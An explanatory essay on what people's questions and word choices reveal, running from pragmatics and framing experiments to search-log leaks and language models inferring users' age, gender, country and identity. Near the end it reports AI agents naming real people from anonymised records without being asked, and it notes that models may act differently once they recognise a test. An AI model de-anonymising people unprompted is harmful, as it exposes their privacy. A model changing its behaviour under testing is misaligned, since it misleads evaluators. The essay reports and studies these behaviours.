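In a 1979 study by the psychologist Herbert Clark, researchers phoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" (A fifth is about 750 ml.) Some callers first said "I want to buy some bourbon", and others said "I've got $5 to spend." Merchants were more likely to give a plain yes or no to callers who said they had $5 to spend, and more likely to tell the others the exact price. They seem to have concluded that callers with $5 only needed to know whether they could afford the bottle.

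Hawkins and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a mathematical model:

1. An asker with goal g tends to choose the question q that they expect to tell them most about g, allowing for the effort of asking: P(q | g) ∝ exp(expected information gain − cost of asking).
2. The answerer turns this round with Bayes' rule to work out which goals probably lie behind the question: P(g | q) ∝ P(q | g) × P(g).
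3. The answerer chooses an answer a that would be useful on average across those goals: P(a | q) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(g | q) × P(truth about g | q, a).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(a) is how readily people give that kind of answer. For example, they say "yes" more readily than they state a price, because it takes less effort. The last factor is the probability that the asker would assign to the truth about whatever they wanted to know after hearing the answer.

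To apply the model to the phone calls, Hawkins and colleagues assumed that 40% of callers really want to know whether the shop takes credit cards. They split the other 60% between wanting the exact price and wanting to know whether it is over $5. The split was even for callers who wanted to buy some whiskey and 1 to 9 for callers with only $5, so 30% of the first group and 6% of the second want the exact price. From the first group to the second, the model's chance of replying with the exact price falls from 18% to 11%, and its chance of giving the correct yes or no rises from 44% to 49%. The merchants' replies differed in the same direction, but the sizes of the differences can't be meaningfully compared because the assumed percentages were guesses.

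To test this properly, Hawkins and colleagues invented a game. A dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale are behind four gates. The asker has to find one of them and can ask one question. The answerer knows where all the animals are and responds by opening one gate. The only questions allowed are "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" and "animal?", so someone looking for the poodle can't ask for it by name.

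It's possible to work through a simplified version by hand. Suppose the asker expects an answerer who takes questions at face value and opens any gate that fits. Someone looking for the poodle then has no chance of seeing it if they ask "dalmatian?", a 1/2 chance with "dog?", a 1/3 chance with "pet?" and a 1/4 chance with "animal?". If askers choose each question in proportion to its chance of success, they will ask:

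| Looking for | "dalmatian?" | "dog?" | "pet?" | "animal?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| Poodle | 0% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Cat | 0% | 0% | 57% | 43% |
| Whale | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An answerer who hears "dog?" reads down the "dog?" column. If all four animals are equally likely goals, the probability that the asker wants the poodle is 46 / (24 + 46), or about 66%. Someone who wanted the dalmatian had a better question available and would probably have used it. By the same reasoning, "pet?" suggests the cat (55%) and "animal?" suggests the whale (56%), even though the dalmatian is also a pet and an animal.

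Real players did much the same. Hawkins and colleagues recruited 125 people online, excluded 11 who said the instructions had confused them, and had everyone play both roles. As askers, people mostly chose the narrowest category that contained their animal. As answerers, they mostly opened the poodle's gate for "dog?", the cat's for "pet?" and the whale's for "animal?". The answers correlated at 0.95 with the full model's predictions and at 0.80 with those of a model that takes questions at face value. The 0.95 is less impressive than it sounds, because the correlations cover only 16 proportions and the researchers tuned one parameter to maximize the fit. Better evidence for the full model is that the face-value model can't explain why anyone who hears "pet?" would favour the cat.

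The answerers in this game inferred the askers' goals correctly. When the same people played as askers, those who wanted the poodle did prefer to ask "dog?". But the game makes this inference easy by giving the answerer a complete list of possible goals and questions, which nobody has in a real conversation. The instructions also encouraged players to think about the other person's point of view. In a pilot version with less of this encouragement, some players seemed to take the questions at face value.

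A second experiment tested how far ahead askers think. The asker wanted either the dalmatian or the poodle, but could only ask "dalmatian?" or "cat?". An asker who thinks ahead and wants the poodle should ask about the cat, because the answerer will realise that anyone who wanted the dalmatian would have asked about it. The 40 participants included in the analysis slightly preferred this strategy (p = 0.058), but the preference disappeared when the researchers analysed only each person's first turn. There is therefore decent evidence that answerers infer goals from questions, but much weaker evidence that askers plan for this.

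### Leading questions as evidence

People also use questions to learn about somebody other than the asker. If a judge asks Maxwell why he hit his teacher, bystanders infer what the judge believes and, from that, what Maxwell is like.

People can often correctly infer from someone's questions which trait the asker has in mind. In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) told participants to find out either whether someone was an extravert or whether someone was an introvert, and had them choose interview questions. In all four studies, participants preferred questions that would elicit evidence for the trait they had in mind. Swann and Giuliano later concluded that the tendency to look for support for one's beliefs about people is fairly widespread, though its form and consequences vary with the circumstances. Someone who hears a string of questions about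 parties can therefore reasonably guess that the asker has an extravert in mind.

The second inference is riskier. Swann and colleagues played tapes of interviews to 155 male students. On some tapes the interviewer asked six questions that assumed the woman she was interviewing was outgoing, for instance about how she would liven up a party. On others she asked six that assumed the opposite, such as "In what situations do you wish you could be more outgoing?" Some students heard only the questions, some only the answers, and some both. They then rated the woman on ten seven-point scales, where higher scores mean more extraverted:

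| What students heard | Introvert questions | Extravert questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 3.77 | 4.98 |
| Answers only | 3.49 | 5.47 |
| Questions and answers | 3.66 | 5.25 |

Students who heard no tape gave an average rating of 4.40, so hearing six questions without any replies moved the ratings by more than half a point in either direction.

These students knew that the questions were biased, and rated them as more biased than the other groups did. The more biased a student thought the questions were, the more extreme his judgement of the woman tended to be (a correlation of 0.41). This would make sense if students assumed that an interviewer wouldn't ask such one-sided questions without a reason.

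Swann and colleagues tested this explanation with another 198 students. They told half of them that the interviewer had never met the woman and had picked her set of questions at random from a fishbowl. Among students who heard only the questions, this removed the effect. Their average ratings were 4.12 after the introvert questions and 4.10 after the extravert ones, compared with 3.74 and 5.05 among students who weren't told how the questions were chosen. Questions picked at random, like the roll of the eight-sided die in the last section, reveal nothing about the asker, and the students were right to ignore them.

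Of the 99 students who heard nothing about a fishbowl, 59 said the interviewer had known nothing about the woman beforehand. This doesn't quite fit Swann and colleagues' suggestion that listeners assume the interviewer has prior knowledge of the person. But only 29 thought the questions were random, so perhaps it is enough for listeners to believe that somebody chose the questions on purpose, even if they couldn't say what the choice was based on.

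Even with the fishbowl, students who heard the answers still rated the woman as more extraverted after the extravert questions (4.89 against 3.87 for those who heard only the answers). The answers misled them because people go along with leading questions. Swann and colleagues re-examined 40 interviews from one of Snyder and Swann's earlier studies and found that respondents had accepted the premise of the questions 97% of the time. About half of the questions were about a trait the respondent didn't have, but this made little difference. Almost everyone has been both shy and sociable at some point, and can find an example when asked.

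The students' judgements in the first experiment were unfounded, because each woman on the tapes had answered both sets of questions. But this doesn't mean that people are usually wrong to treat a leading question as evidence. To measure how a question affects listeners, an experimenter has to choose questions independently of the facts. This removes the usual connection between what people ask and what they know, so an inference that works well in daily life will fail in the laboratory. Swann and colleagues think listeners' assumptions about leading questions are probably accurate most of the time, but their experiments couldn't test this.

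Newspapers can exploit the same assumptions. In 1981 Wegner, who also worked on the interview experiments, published a study with other colleagues about innuendo in the press, including headlines phrased as questions. According to Swann and colleagues' summary, people tended to think Maxwell guilty whether they read "Did Maxwell strike his teacher?" or "Maxwell did not strike his teacher." Even the denial suggests that someone has accused him. In a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, hints linking a politician's sudden resignation to a scandal investigation made people think less of the politician than a control group did.

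None of this shows how often a newspaper that prints such a question has evidence for what the question implies. A reader who trusts a careful newspaper may be right to become suspicious, but a careless or malicious editor can raise the same suspicion without making a claim that anyone could prove false.

### What respondents learn from a survey

Even when survey researchers avoid leading questions, respondents can pick up hints from the answer choices. In a study that the psychologist Norbert Schwarz published with three colleagues in 1985, German adults reported how much television they watched each day. One group had a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's scale ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". In the first group, 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the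 second.

Most people don't know exactly how much television they watch, and they report watching more when the answer scale lists longer times. Schwarz favours the explanation that they assume the researcher knows roughly what is normal and has put it near the middle of the scale, so they place themselves accordingly. They may instead avoid the ends of any scale, which wouldn't require any thoughts about the researcher. But respondents who saw the longer times also gave higher estimates of how much other people watch, which suggests that they took the scale as information about what is normal.

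As with the leading questions, the researchers had chosen the scales to suit the experiment, so at least one group relied on a meaningless hint. In an ordinary survey the hint might be useful, because a competent researcher tests the answer options first and adjusts them until they suit most respondents.

A participant in a psychology experiment who assumes that the experimenter is following the normal rules of conversation can look irrational when the experimenter has broken them. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgment in a Social Context*, describes a common complaint that research of the time treated people as isolated processors of information and neglected the social context in which they make judgements.

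### Two wordings with the same meaning

A speaker's choice of words can be informative even when the alternatives mean the same thing. Psychologists long treated it as a mistake to respond differently to "half full" and "half empty", since both describe the same glass. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that such descriptions can be logically equivalent without being *information equivalent*. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision at hand from the speaker's choice between them.

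In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe one of their experiments, in which some participants had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. Everyone rolled six times and then described the result. The researchers had secretly weighted the dice so that surprising results came up often. When black and white came up three times each, participants could say either that black had come up three times out of six or that white had. Among those whose die had one black side, 83% described the result in terms of black, compared with only 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whichever colour came up more often than they expected.

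A listener who knows this can infer something about a die they have never seen. Suppose the two kinds of die are equally common and somebody reports that black came up three times out of six. By Bayes' rule, the chance that their die has only one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. By the last section's measure, the speaker's choice of wording gives an average of about 0.17 bits of information about which die they have. This is slightly more than the 0.13 bits from the clinical shorthand, even though the two descriptions of the dice are true in the same circumstances.

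Listeners seem to make use of this. In another experiment, participants were given a full glass of water and an empty one. They were asked to pour water from one to the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. They chose the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than for a half-full one. Sher and McKenzie found the same pattern with cups that were a quarter full or three-quarters full. Follow-up questionnaires showed that participants had no idea what the experiment was about, so they had apparently picked up the hint without trying to.

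These experiments have an advantage over the ones on leading questions because they test both speakers and listeners. Speakers chose their words according to what they had expected, and listeners' inferences about those expectations were in the right direction. In earlier studies by McKenzie and Nelson, listeners accurately inferred the speaker's starting point from the wording of written descriptions of cups and medical treatments.

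People's wording can reveal their opinions as well as their expectations. Sher and McKenzie had participants read about a research team and then describe it to an imaginary supervisor. Some read about brilliant researchers with revolutionary successes and valiant failures, and others about an incompetent team with the same success rate. Participants were much more likely to give the brilliant team's record as a success rate and the incompetent team's as a failure rate.

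In a preliminary experiment about a disease that threatens 600 people, participants first chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 of them and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. They then described both options to a committee. 81% of those who preferred the certain option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A committee member could therefore have learned something about the speaker's opinion from a description meant to be purely factual.

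These findings are about statements and requests, but questions can also be worded in equivalent ways. "Is the shop open?", "Isn't the shop open?" and "Is the shop open or not?" all have the same two possible answers. *On Polar Questions*, by van Rooy and Šafářová, shows that these three types of question are not interchangeable in context. The second would sound strange from somebody who had no reason to expect either answer. People who ask "What percentage of patients die?" probably also have somewhat different expectations from people who ask "What percentage survive?", although the experiments with dice and cups don't test that.

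Psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect of wording comes from inferences like these. People like ground beef better when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out two explanations. The traditional one is that "lean" brings nicer things to mind. The other is that buyers take "75% lean" to mean that the beef is leaner than usual. Both predict that people will prefer the lean label, so the preference alone isn't evidence for one over the other.

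The inference should also depend on whether the listener trusts the speaker. A butcher trying to sell meat would write "75% lean" rather than "25% fat" almost regardless of what he thought of it, so shoppers can infer little from his wording. Leong and Lim (2018) found that when speakers and listeners had conflicting interests, speakers no longer chose their wording consistently, and listeners stopped drawing systematically different conclusions from it. We would expect this from Grice's account, because his rules describe people who are trying to cooperate.

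### Guessing what an experiment is about

People sometimes act on what they think the asker wants, which the psychiatrist Martin Orne considered a serious problem for experiments. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962), he argues that participants usually want to be a "good subject", so they try to work out the experimenter's hypothesis and behave in a way that supports it. He calls the clues they use *demand characteristics*. These include the questions themselves, campus rumours, the look of the laboratory and the experimenter's manner. The order of events can also reveal the purpose. If participants take a test, receive some treatment and then take the test again, they will all realise that the experimenter expects a change.

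Orne first shows how far people will go for an experimenter. When he asked some acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups, they tended to ask "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, tended to respond to the same instruction by asking "Where?" His team also tried to invent a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. They took away each participant's watch and gave them about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on every sheet. The experimenter gave up before they did, after five and a half hours. In another version, participants had to tear each sheet into at least 32 pieces after finishing it, and they still carried on for hours. Afterwards they said they had taken it for an endurance test or something similar. Orne admits that this work was highly informal, with three or four people in each group. It shows that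 participants will invent a purpose when they can't see one, and that they may get it wrong.

He also reports a more careful experiment on sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours with little to see or hear and sometimes become confused or distressed. Orne suspected that some of these effects came from the way researchers treated their participants. He put people in a room for four hours with very little deprivation, since it was well lit and had comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. But they first had to sign an alarming release form, and the room had a red panic button. A control group of ten spent the same time in the same conditions without the button, and knew that they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of the differences were significant at the lenient 10% level. The result is good evidence that expectations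 matter, but it doesn't show which clue created them, because the panic-button group had several reasons to expect trouble and the controls had an explicit reason not to expect it.

It is harder to show that participants guess the hypothesis correctly and then act on the guess. In one of Orne's studies of hypnosis, the effect appeared only in participants who could put the experimenter's hypothesis into words. But they might have inferred the hypothesis from their own behavior. To address this, Orne suggests describing the whole procedure to a separate group who don't go through it, then asking what they think the experimenter wants to prove and how they would have behaved. If the behavior they describe matches what real participants do, demand characteristics could explain the result, though Orne calls this method an approximation and not a proof.

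It's also hard to find out afterwards what participants guessed. They know that seeing through an experiment may disqualify them, and the experimenter doesn't want to throw away data, so both have an interest in believing that the participant suspected nothing. Orne calls this a "pact of ignorance".

A correct guess doesn't always help the experimenter, either. Orne suspected that the most powerful clues are those that convey the purpose without making it obvious. If the purpose is unclear, different participants guess different things and the effects don't add up. If it is too obvious, participants may lean over backwards to be honest and push the results the other way. (Researchers who test language models have a similar worry, that a model may behave differently once it recognises a test.)

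Later evidence suggests that the problem is smaller, at least in online survey experiments. In 2019 the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five survey experiments online with more than 12,000 participants, and told some of them what the researchers expected to find, which made no difference to the results. Even offering people money to respond as expected didn't consistently produce the effect that Orne feared. This shows that people can know what an asker hopes to hear and still not say it. But the participants answered a short survey at home, with no experimenter in the room, so the finding doesn't tell us much about people who spend four hours in a laboratory with a panic button.

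## What search and chat logs have revealed about their users

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and Orne worried about how this affects their behaviour. When people type a question into a search engine, they are mostly thinking about the answer. Search engines and chatbots record these questions in *logs*, which show what people ask when something in their own lives depends on the answer. Logs also preserve the ordinary connection between what people ask and what is true of them, which the experiments on leading questions had to break. But companies rarely let outsiders see their logs, and the best-known release happened by mistake.

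### The AOL release

On 4 August 2006 the research arm of AOL, then a large American internet company, posted a file of its users' searches online for other researchers. The file contained 21,011,340 queries made from 657,426 accounts between March and May that year, according to the World Privacy Forum's *Public Comments* (2006), a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but that number stayed the same throughout, so anyone could read three months of one person's searches in order.

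Two reporters at *The New York Times* examined the searches of AOL user 4417749, who had looked for landscapers in the small city of Lilburn, Georgia, for homes sold in a particular subdivision, and for several people with the surname Arnold. They compared these clues with phone listings and contacted Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn. When they read her some of the queries, she replied, "Those are my searches," according to iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records*. She let the newspaper print her name.

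Finding her took a combination of queries. Thousands of people live in Lilburn and many Americans are named Arnold, but very few people in Lilburn have that name.

The searches were a much poorer guide to her health. She told the reporters that she often researched her friends' medical problems to reassure them, so a stranger who saw her searches for hand tremors, dry mouth and bipolar disorder might well have mistakenly thought she was ill. People look up illnesses they don't have far more often than they look for a landscaper in a town where they don't live.

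AOL took the file down within three days, but others had already copied it, and copies are still online. In a statement that appears in TechCrunch's *AOL* (2006), the company apologised and said that it had supplied no personally identifiable data with the records, but that search queries "can sometimes include such information". AOL's chief technology officer resigned about two weeks later, and an insider told the press that the company had fired the researcher responsible and a supervisor. Users sued, and in 2013 a judge approved a settlement of about $5 million, which ended the litigation, according to MediaPost's *AOL's $5 Million Data Valdez Settlement Wins Approval*.

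A month after AOL released the search histories of roughly 658,000 users, Search Engine Watch's *Class Action Lawsuit Filed Against AOL Over Search Data Release* cited only one positive identification. Many more users were probably identifiable, but someone had to read each history, guess whose it was and check the guess by hand.

### Age, gender and place

Jones, Kumar, Pang and Tomkins, all of Yahoo, automated part of this work in *I Know What You Did Last Summer* (2007). They trained simple classifiers, programs that sort examples into categories, to predict a user's gender, age and location from a sequence of queries. Combining these predictions let them make the list of candidate users 300 to 600 times shorter than chance would allow, a gain of 8 or 9 bits. In a log the size of AOL's, that would leave between about 1,100 and 2,200 accounts, far too many to identify anyone but few enough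 that one more good clue would help a lot.

The method still worked after names and numbers were deleted from the queries, so it didn't depend on people searching for themselves. The paper also describes an attack by someone who knows the user personally, such as a colleague or a former partner. A few guesses about what the user would search for could be very effective at picking out their searches.

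A classifier has to learn from examples with known answers, but a search company doesn't know most of its users' ages. *Inferring the Demographics of Search Users* describes how researchers trained a model on Facebook users who had shared both their traits and their Likes, then matched Likes to searches on the same topics. They measured the model's performance by AUC, which for gender is the chance that it correctly tells a randomly chosen woman from a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.84 for gender and 0.77 for age using Likes, and 0.80 and 0.74 using searches.

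The matching kept only the topic of each search, not its wording. So topics alone reveal a fair amount about a user's gender and age, even if the user's wording isn't distinctive.

### Searches that come before a cancer diagnosis

Sometimes searches reveal something the searcher doesn't know yet. Pancreatic cancer is hard to catch early because its first symptoms, such as indigestion and back pain, usually have harmless causes. Paparrizos, White and Horvitz looked for early signs of it in Bing's search logs from October 2013 to May 2015 (*Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, 2016).

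The researchers had no medical records, so they looked for people who had typed a first-person query such as "Just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They found 3,203, of whom 1,072 had searched for at least one relevant symptom beforehand. The comparison group was about 3 million people who had searched for the symptoms but never for the disease. The researchers left out anyone with more than a fifth of their searches about health, because such people probably worked in health care. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, using only searches from at least a week before the first query that reported a diagnosis.

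The order of the searches helped identify who had cancer. A search for back pain was a sign against cancer, presumably because so many healthy people have back pain, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellowing skin was a sign of it. The strongest clue was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up.

How many cases the classifier finds depends on how many false alarms one accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of the comparison group that the classifier wrongly flags. For 337 people whose searches went back far enough, Paparrizos and colleagues compared predictions made at different times before the person reported a diagnosis:

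| False-positive rate | Cases found 1 week before | Cases found 21 weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7.1% | 6.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.4% | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 36.2% | 32.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 71.8% | 61.4% |

The bottom row would be useless in practice, although it looks the most impressive. The comparison group for this test had 945,394 people, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10 means about 94,500 false alarms for 242 correct alarms. At 1 in 100,000, there would be about nine false alarms and 24 correct alarms.

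Across the full data set, the strictest setting would correctly flag 52 people and wrongly flag 30. A flagged person would therefore have about a 63% chance of later reporting a diagnosis, compared with roughly 1 in 2,800 for everyone in the data. But this setting would flag only about 5% of the people who later reported a diagnosis.

More than 40% of the users who reported a diagnosis searched for treatments in the following weeks, while only 0.5% of the comparison group ever did. Most of those who reported a diagnosis were probably patients or close to one. Some may not have had the condition themselves, since people search on behalf of relatives and share computers.

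A more serious worry is that the comparison group contained nobody who had searched for pancreatic cancer without reporting a diagnosis, and these are the people a classifier is most likely to mistake for patients. Paparrizos and colleagues also applied a model to separate logs that included such people and got similar results. They say that only clinical trials could show whether such a model would help patients.

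### ChatGPT histories without the self-descriptions

Chat messages are usually longer than searches, and a language model can make guesses from them without first learning from thousands of labelled users. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that such models can infer personal traits from Reddit comments. Zaman and Garimella tested a model on private conversations. They recruited people through Clickworker, a website that pays for small online tasks. In February 2026 the participants uploaded their complete ChatGPT histories and gave their age, gender and country in a survey. Of the 1,057 people in the main analysis, 456 lived in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan.

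The test had three steps:

1. A language model, Llama 3.3, reads each message and flags any in which users state their own age, gender, religion or similar facts. Its instructions give "I am a single mom of two" as an example to flag and "How do I pay my loan?" as one to let through. Flagged messages go no further.
2. The same model reads the first 5% of a user's messages, in order, and guesses the user's age bracket, gender and country. It gives a short reason for each guess.
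3. The model guesses again from the first 10%, the first 15% and so on, up to the complete history.

The researchers deliberately used the same model to filter the messages and to make the guesses, so anything that helps with a guess comes from a message the model had not classified as a self-description.

#### How F1 works

The share of guesses that are right, or *accuracy*, can be misleading when one group is larger than another. About two-thirds of the donors were men, so a program that ignored the messages and always answered "man" would be right 66% of the time. Zaman and Garimella therefore used the *F1 score*, which combines two quantities. For women, *precision* is the share of the model's "woman" guesses that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the actual women that it recognises. With complete histories, the model's guesses were:

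| | Guessed "woman" | Guessed "man" | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 women | 181 | 165 | 14 |
| 697 men | 56 | 623 | 18 |

Precision for women is 181 / (181 + 56), or 76%. Recall is 181 / 360, or 50%. The F1 score is an average that stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.61 for women and 0.84 for men. The weighted F1, which averages these scores in proportion to group size, is 0.76. Always answering "man" would score 0.79 for men and 0 for women, or 0.52 overall.

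#### The scores

With complete histories, the model did better than this sort of fixed answer on all three traits:

| Trait | F1, always the most common answer | F1, model | Accuracy, always the most common answer | Accuracy, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 | 40% | 52% |

The model's advantage looks larger in F1 score than in accuracy, because always guessing the same group scores zero for every other group. In accuracy, the model beat that fixed guess by 38 percentage points for country but only 10 for gender and 12 for age. It chose among four age brackets and was wrong about nearly half of the users.

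The model's performance looks even worse when measured with information theory. Its guess about gender provides about 0.17 bits of information about the user's actual gender, about as much as people revealed about a die when they chose to mention the black side or the white one. A complete ChatGPT history surely contains more information, so a better guesser could probably do much better. These figures come from only one model, Llama 3.3, which was already more than a year old when the donors uploaded their histories.

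Much of what the model could work out about users came from their early messages. Using the first 5% of messages, it was right about gender 73% of the time, and the remaining 95% added only three percentage points. Accuracy rose more for age, from 43% to 52%, and most for country, from 59% to 81%. But 5% of a long history can be dozens of messages, so these results don't show what a single question reveals.

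An earlier version of the study, from May 2026, reported much higher F1 scores of 0.90 for gender and 0.84 for age. The researchers had stopped at the first guess that matched the survey and counted it as correct, which gave the model up to 20 attempts at each user. Under that rule, tossing a coin for each attempt would get almost everyone's gender right. The November version scores the model's guess from the complete history.

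### Whom the model got wrong

The model did worst with women, Pakistanis and older users. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and half of the women. It placed 95% of Indian users in the right country, 81% of Brazilians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis. It identified the correct age bracket for 69% of users aged 18 to 24, and that figure fell with each older bracket, to zero for the 59 people aged 45 or over.

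The model's stated reasons suggest how this happened. It treated modern software as a sign of youth, so it placed older users who discussed 3D animation in the 25–34 bracket. It also placed older people who asked for help with a CV there, and it tended to treat short messages as a sign of youth. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but most of the model's errors were ones that this reasoning would produce.

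There may be a duller explanation for the oldest group. Only 6% of the donors were 45 or over. A guesser who has to name a single bracket, and who expects most ChatGPT users to be young, will often do best by naming a younger one even when there are some signs of age. The model might have noticed these signs without finding them strong enough. (Chatbot companies that predict users' ages mainly want to separate children from adults, which a study with no children in it can't test.)

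Giving the model more of a user's messages didn't reliably correct its errors. It correctly identified 46% of women from the first quarter of their messages, 51% from the first half and 50% from all of them. The share of Brazilians it correctly identified fell from 94% with the first quarter of their messages to 81% with all of them.

Many of the correct guesses were easy. Anyone who writes to ChatGPT in Portuguese and lives in one of these four countries almost certainly lives in Brazil, although the model had to choose from all countries. A student who asks how to prepare for the JEE, the entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, is very probably in India. The filter lets this question through because the student hasn't stated a nationality, but most people would say the question revealed it.

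The study therefore can't separate what users ask about from how they write. The JEE student may also use Indian English, mention rupees and write in a style typical of teenagers, and the model receives all of these clues together. To find out which clue matters, a researcher would need different people asking the same thing, or one person's question in several wordings, and ordinary logs seldom contain either.

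The people in these logs may also differ from those outside them. Zaman and Garimella note that their donors were younger, more comfortable with technology and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. People with something to hide are presumably less willing to sell a researcher their complete chat history. The donors also read ChatGPT's replies as they went, so many of their messages were reactions to an answer. An answerer who sees only a list of questions would not have those reactions.

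### Chats, searches and videos

For 212 of the Indian donors, Zaman and Garimella also had histories from Google and YouTube, and the same model made guesses from each source separately:

| Source | F1 for age | F1 for gender | Women recognised, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages | 0.54 | 0.88 | 20 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 23 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 22 |
| YouTube videos watched | 0.39 | 0.86 | 18 |

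The gender scores look high because 174 of these 212 people were men, and always answering "man" would score 0.74. The difference between the best and worst sources is due to five women, so ranking the sources would be unwise. ChatGPT has a clearer lead for age, but the model did not recognise any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

For both traits, the model did worst with the videos people had watched. This makes sense, because people decide what to search for, while a video may play automatically or someone else in the house may have chosen it.

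Searches were especially revealing about religion. The model reached an F1 of 0.83 with YouTube searches, largely because people had looked for prayers and rituals by name. It inferred income much less reliably. Well-paid people also search for directions and homework help, and low-income students research expensive products and how to register a business. Such searches reflect people's curiosity, which may have little to do with what they can afford.

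In these results, a ChatGPT history seems to reveal age and gender about as well as the searches and viewing habits that advertisers have relied on for two decades. The results don't support the idea that chatbots expose people in a way that search engines never did.

### How much people state outright

Before filtering the donated histories, Zaman and Garimella also had a language model label all 1,242,109 messages for personal information, which it found in 34.5% of them. Most of this information was indirect. Work and education made up a quarter of the labelled messages, and habits and lifestyle nearly a fifth, while statements about age made up 1.5% and statements about gender 0.3%.

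The 34.5% figure probably overstates how much people say about themselves. The model had instructions to assume that users were asking about themselves unless they clearly said otherwise. Under that rule, Thelma Arnold's searches about her friends' symptoms would all count as information about her own health.

The results are very different with another definition of private disclosure and another set of people. *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, found private disclosures in 8% of 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. The study concentrated on details such as names, locations, bank details and passwords, and left out religion and political views because these usually come up only indirectly. The conversations came from users who had created a public link to share them. Many hadn't expected search engines to list these links,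 but people who share a conversation with a friend have probably already decided that it isn't very private.

The two studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether people disclose more over time. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of the disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter of the conversation. Among Zaman and Garimella's donors, the disclosure rate stayed roughly constant from the start of a history to the end. Both findings could be right, since the first study measured change within a conversation and the second measured it over months of use. People may open up during a long conversation but start the next one as cautious as before.

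### Putting names to histories

In 2006, two reporters traced one AOL user. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to an AI *agent*, a language model that can search the web and decide what to do next. They first removed histories in which users had plainly identified themselves, for example by searching for their own names. From the rest, they selected 40 that looked especially rich in clues. For 10 of these, the agent found a name that the researchers could support with public evidence.

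The 40 histories were far from typical, so this result doesn't mean that an agent could name a quarter of all AOL users. The 10 names are also less certain than Arnold's, because she confirmed that the searches were hers, while Ko and colleagues relied on matching searches to public records. On the other hand, much of what was on the web in 2006 has since disappeared, so the agent may have been right about some people whom nobody could check. Identifying people from their searches clearly takes less human work than it did in 2006.

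Once a search history is linked to a name, searches about debt, divorce or illness reveal something about that person, or seem to. Thelma Arnold, whom reporters identified from search logs that AOL released in 2006, had the chance to explain her search for hand tremors, but other people may not get to explain theirs.

Ko and colleagues also ran agents on anonymised chat logs and on interviews in which people described how they use AI. The agents again traced some of the profiles to specific people. As with the searches, the combination of details identified them.

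The agents sometimes identified people when nobody had asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents artificial cases, each with an anonymous record and background material that pointed to one person. Even when the task was harmless analysis, an agent running Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. When the task was explicitly to identify someone, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded in 19 of 20. Each case had exactly one correct match, which real life doesn't guarantee. An instruction to protect people's privacy could suppress the identifications, but the agents then did worse at their assigned task.

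## Experiments on how well language models infer a writer's traits

Few logs reliably record who typed what, so to measure how well a model can work out people's traits, researchers collect writing by authors whose traits they know, or think they know. They remove the names, ask the model to guess each author's age, sex, home town and so on, and count the correct guesses. For comparison, people or simpler programs guess from the same texts.

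### Reddit comments and the hook turn

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) sampled 520 profiles from Reddit, a website of discussion forums, and had nine language models guess up to eight traits of each writer from their comments. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits tested, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%.

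The models often needed only a small clue to infer a trait. In one example, which Staab and colleagues invented to resemble the real comments, someone complains about a "nasty intersection" on the way to work where they always get stuck waiting for a hook turn. A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and Melbourne is known for them. GPT-4 named Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason.

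GPT-4 was most accurate on sex (98%), place of birth (93%) and relationship status (92%), and least accurate on income (63%, based on only 40 cases). Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% right overall, and the largest got 66%. GPT-4 also easily beat the specialised programs from a 2018 author-profiling competition. Staab and colleagues estimate that human readers take 240 times as long as the models and cost 100 times as much.

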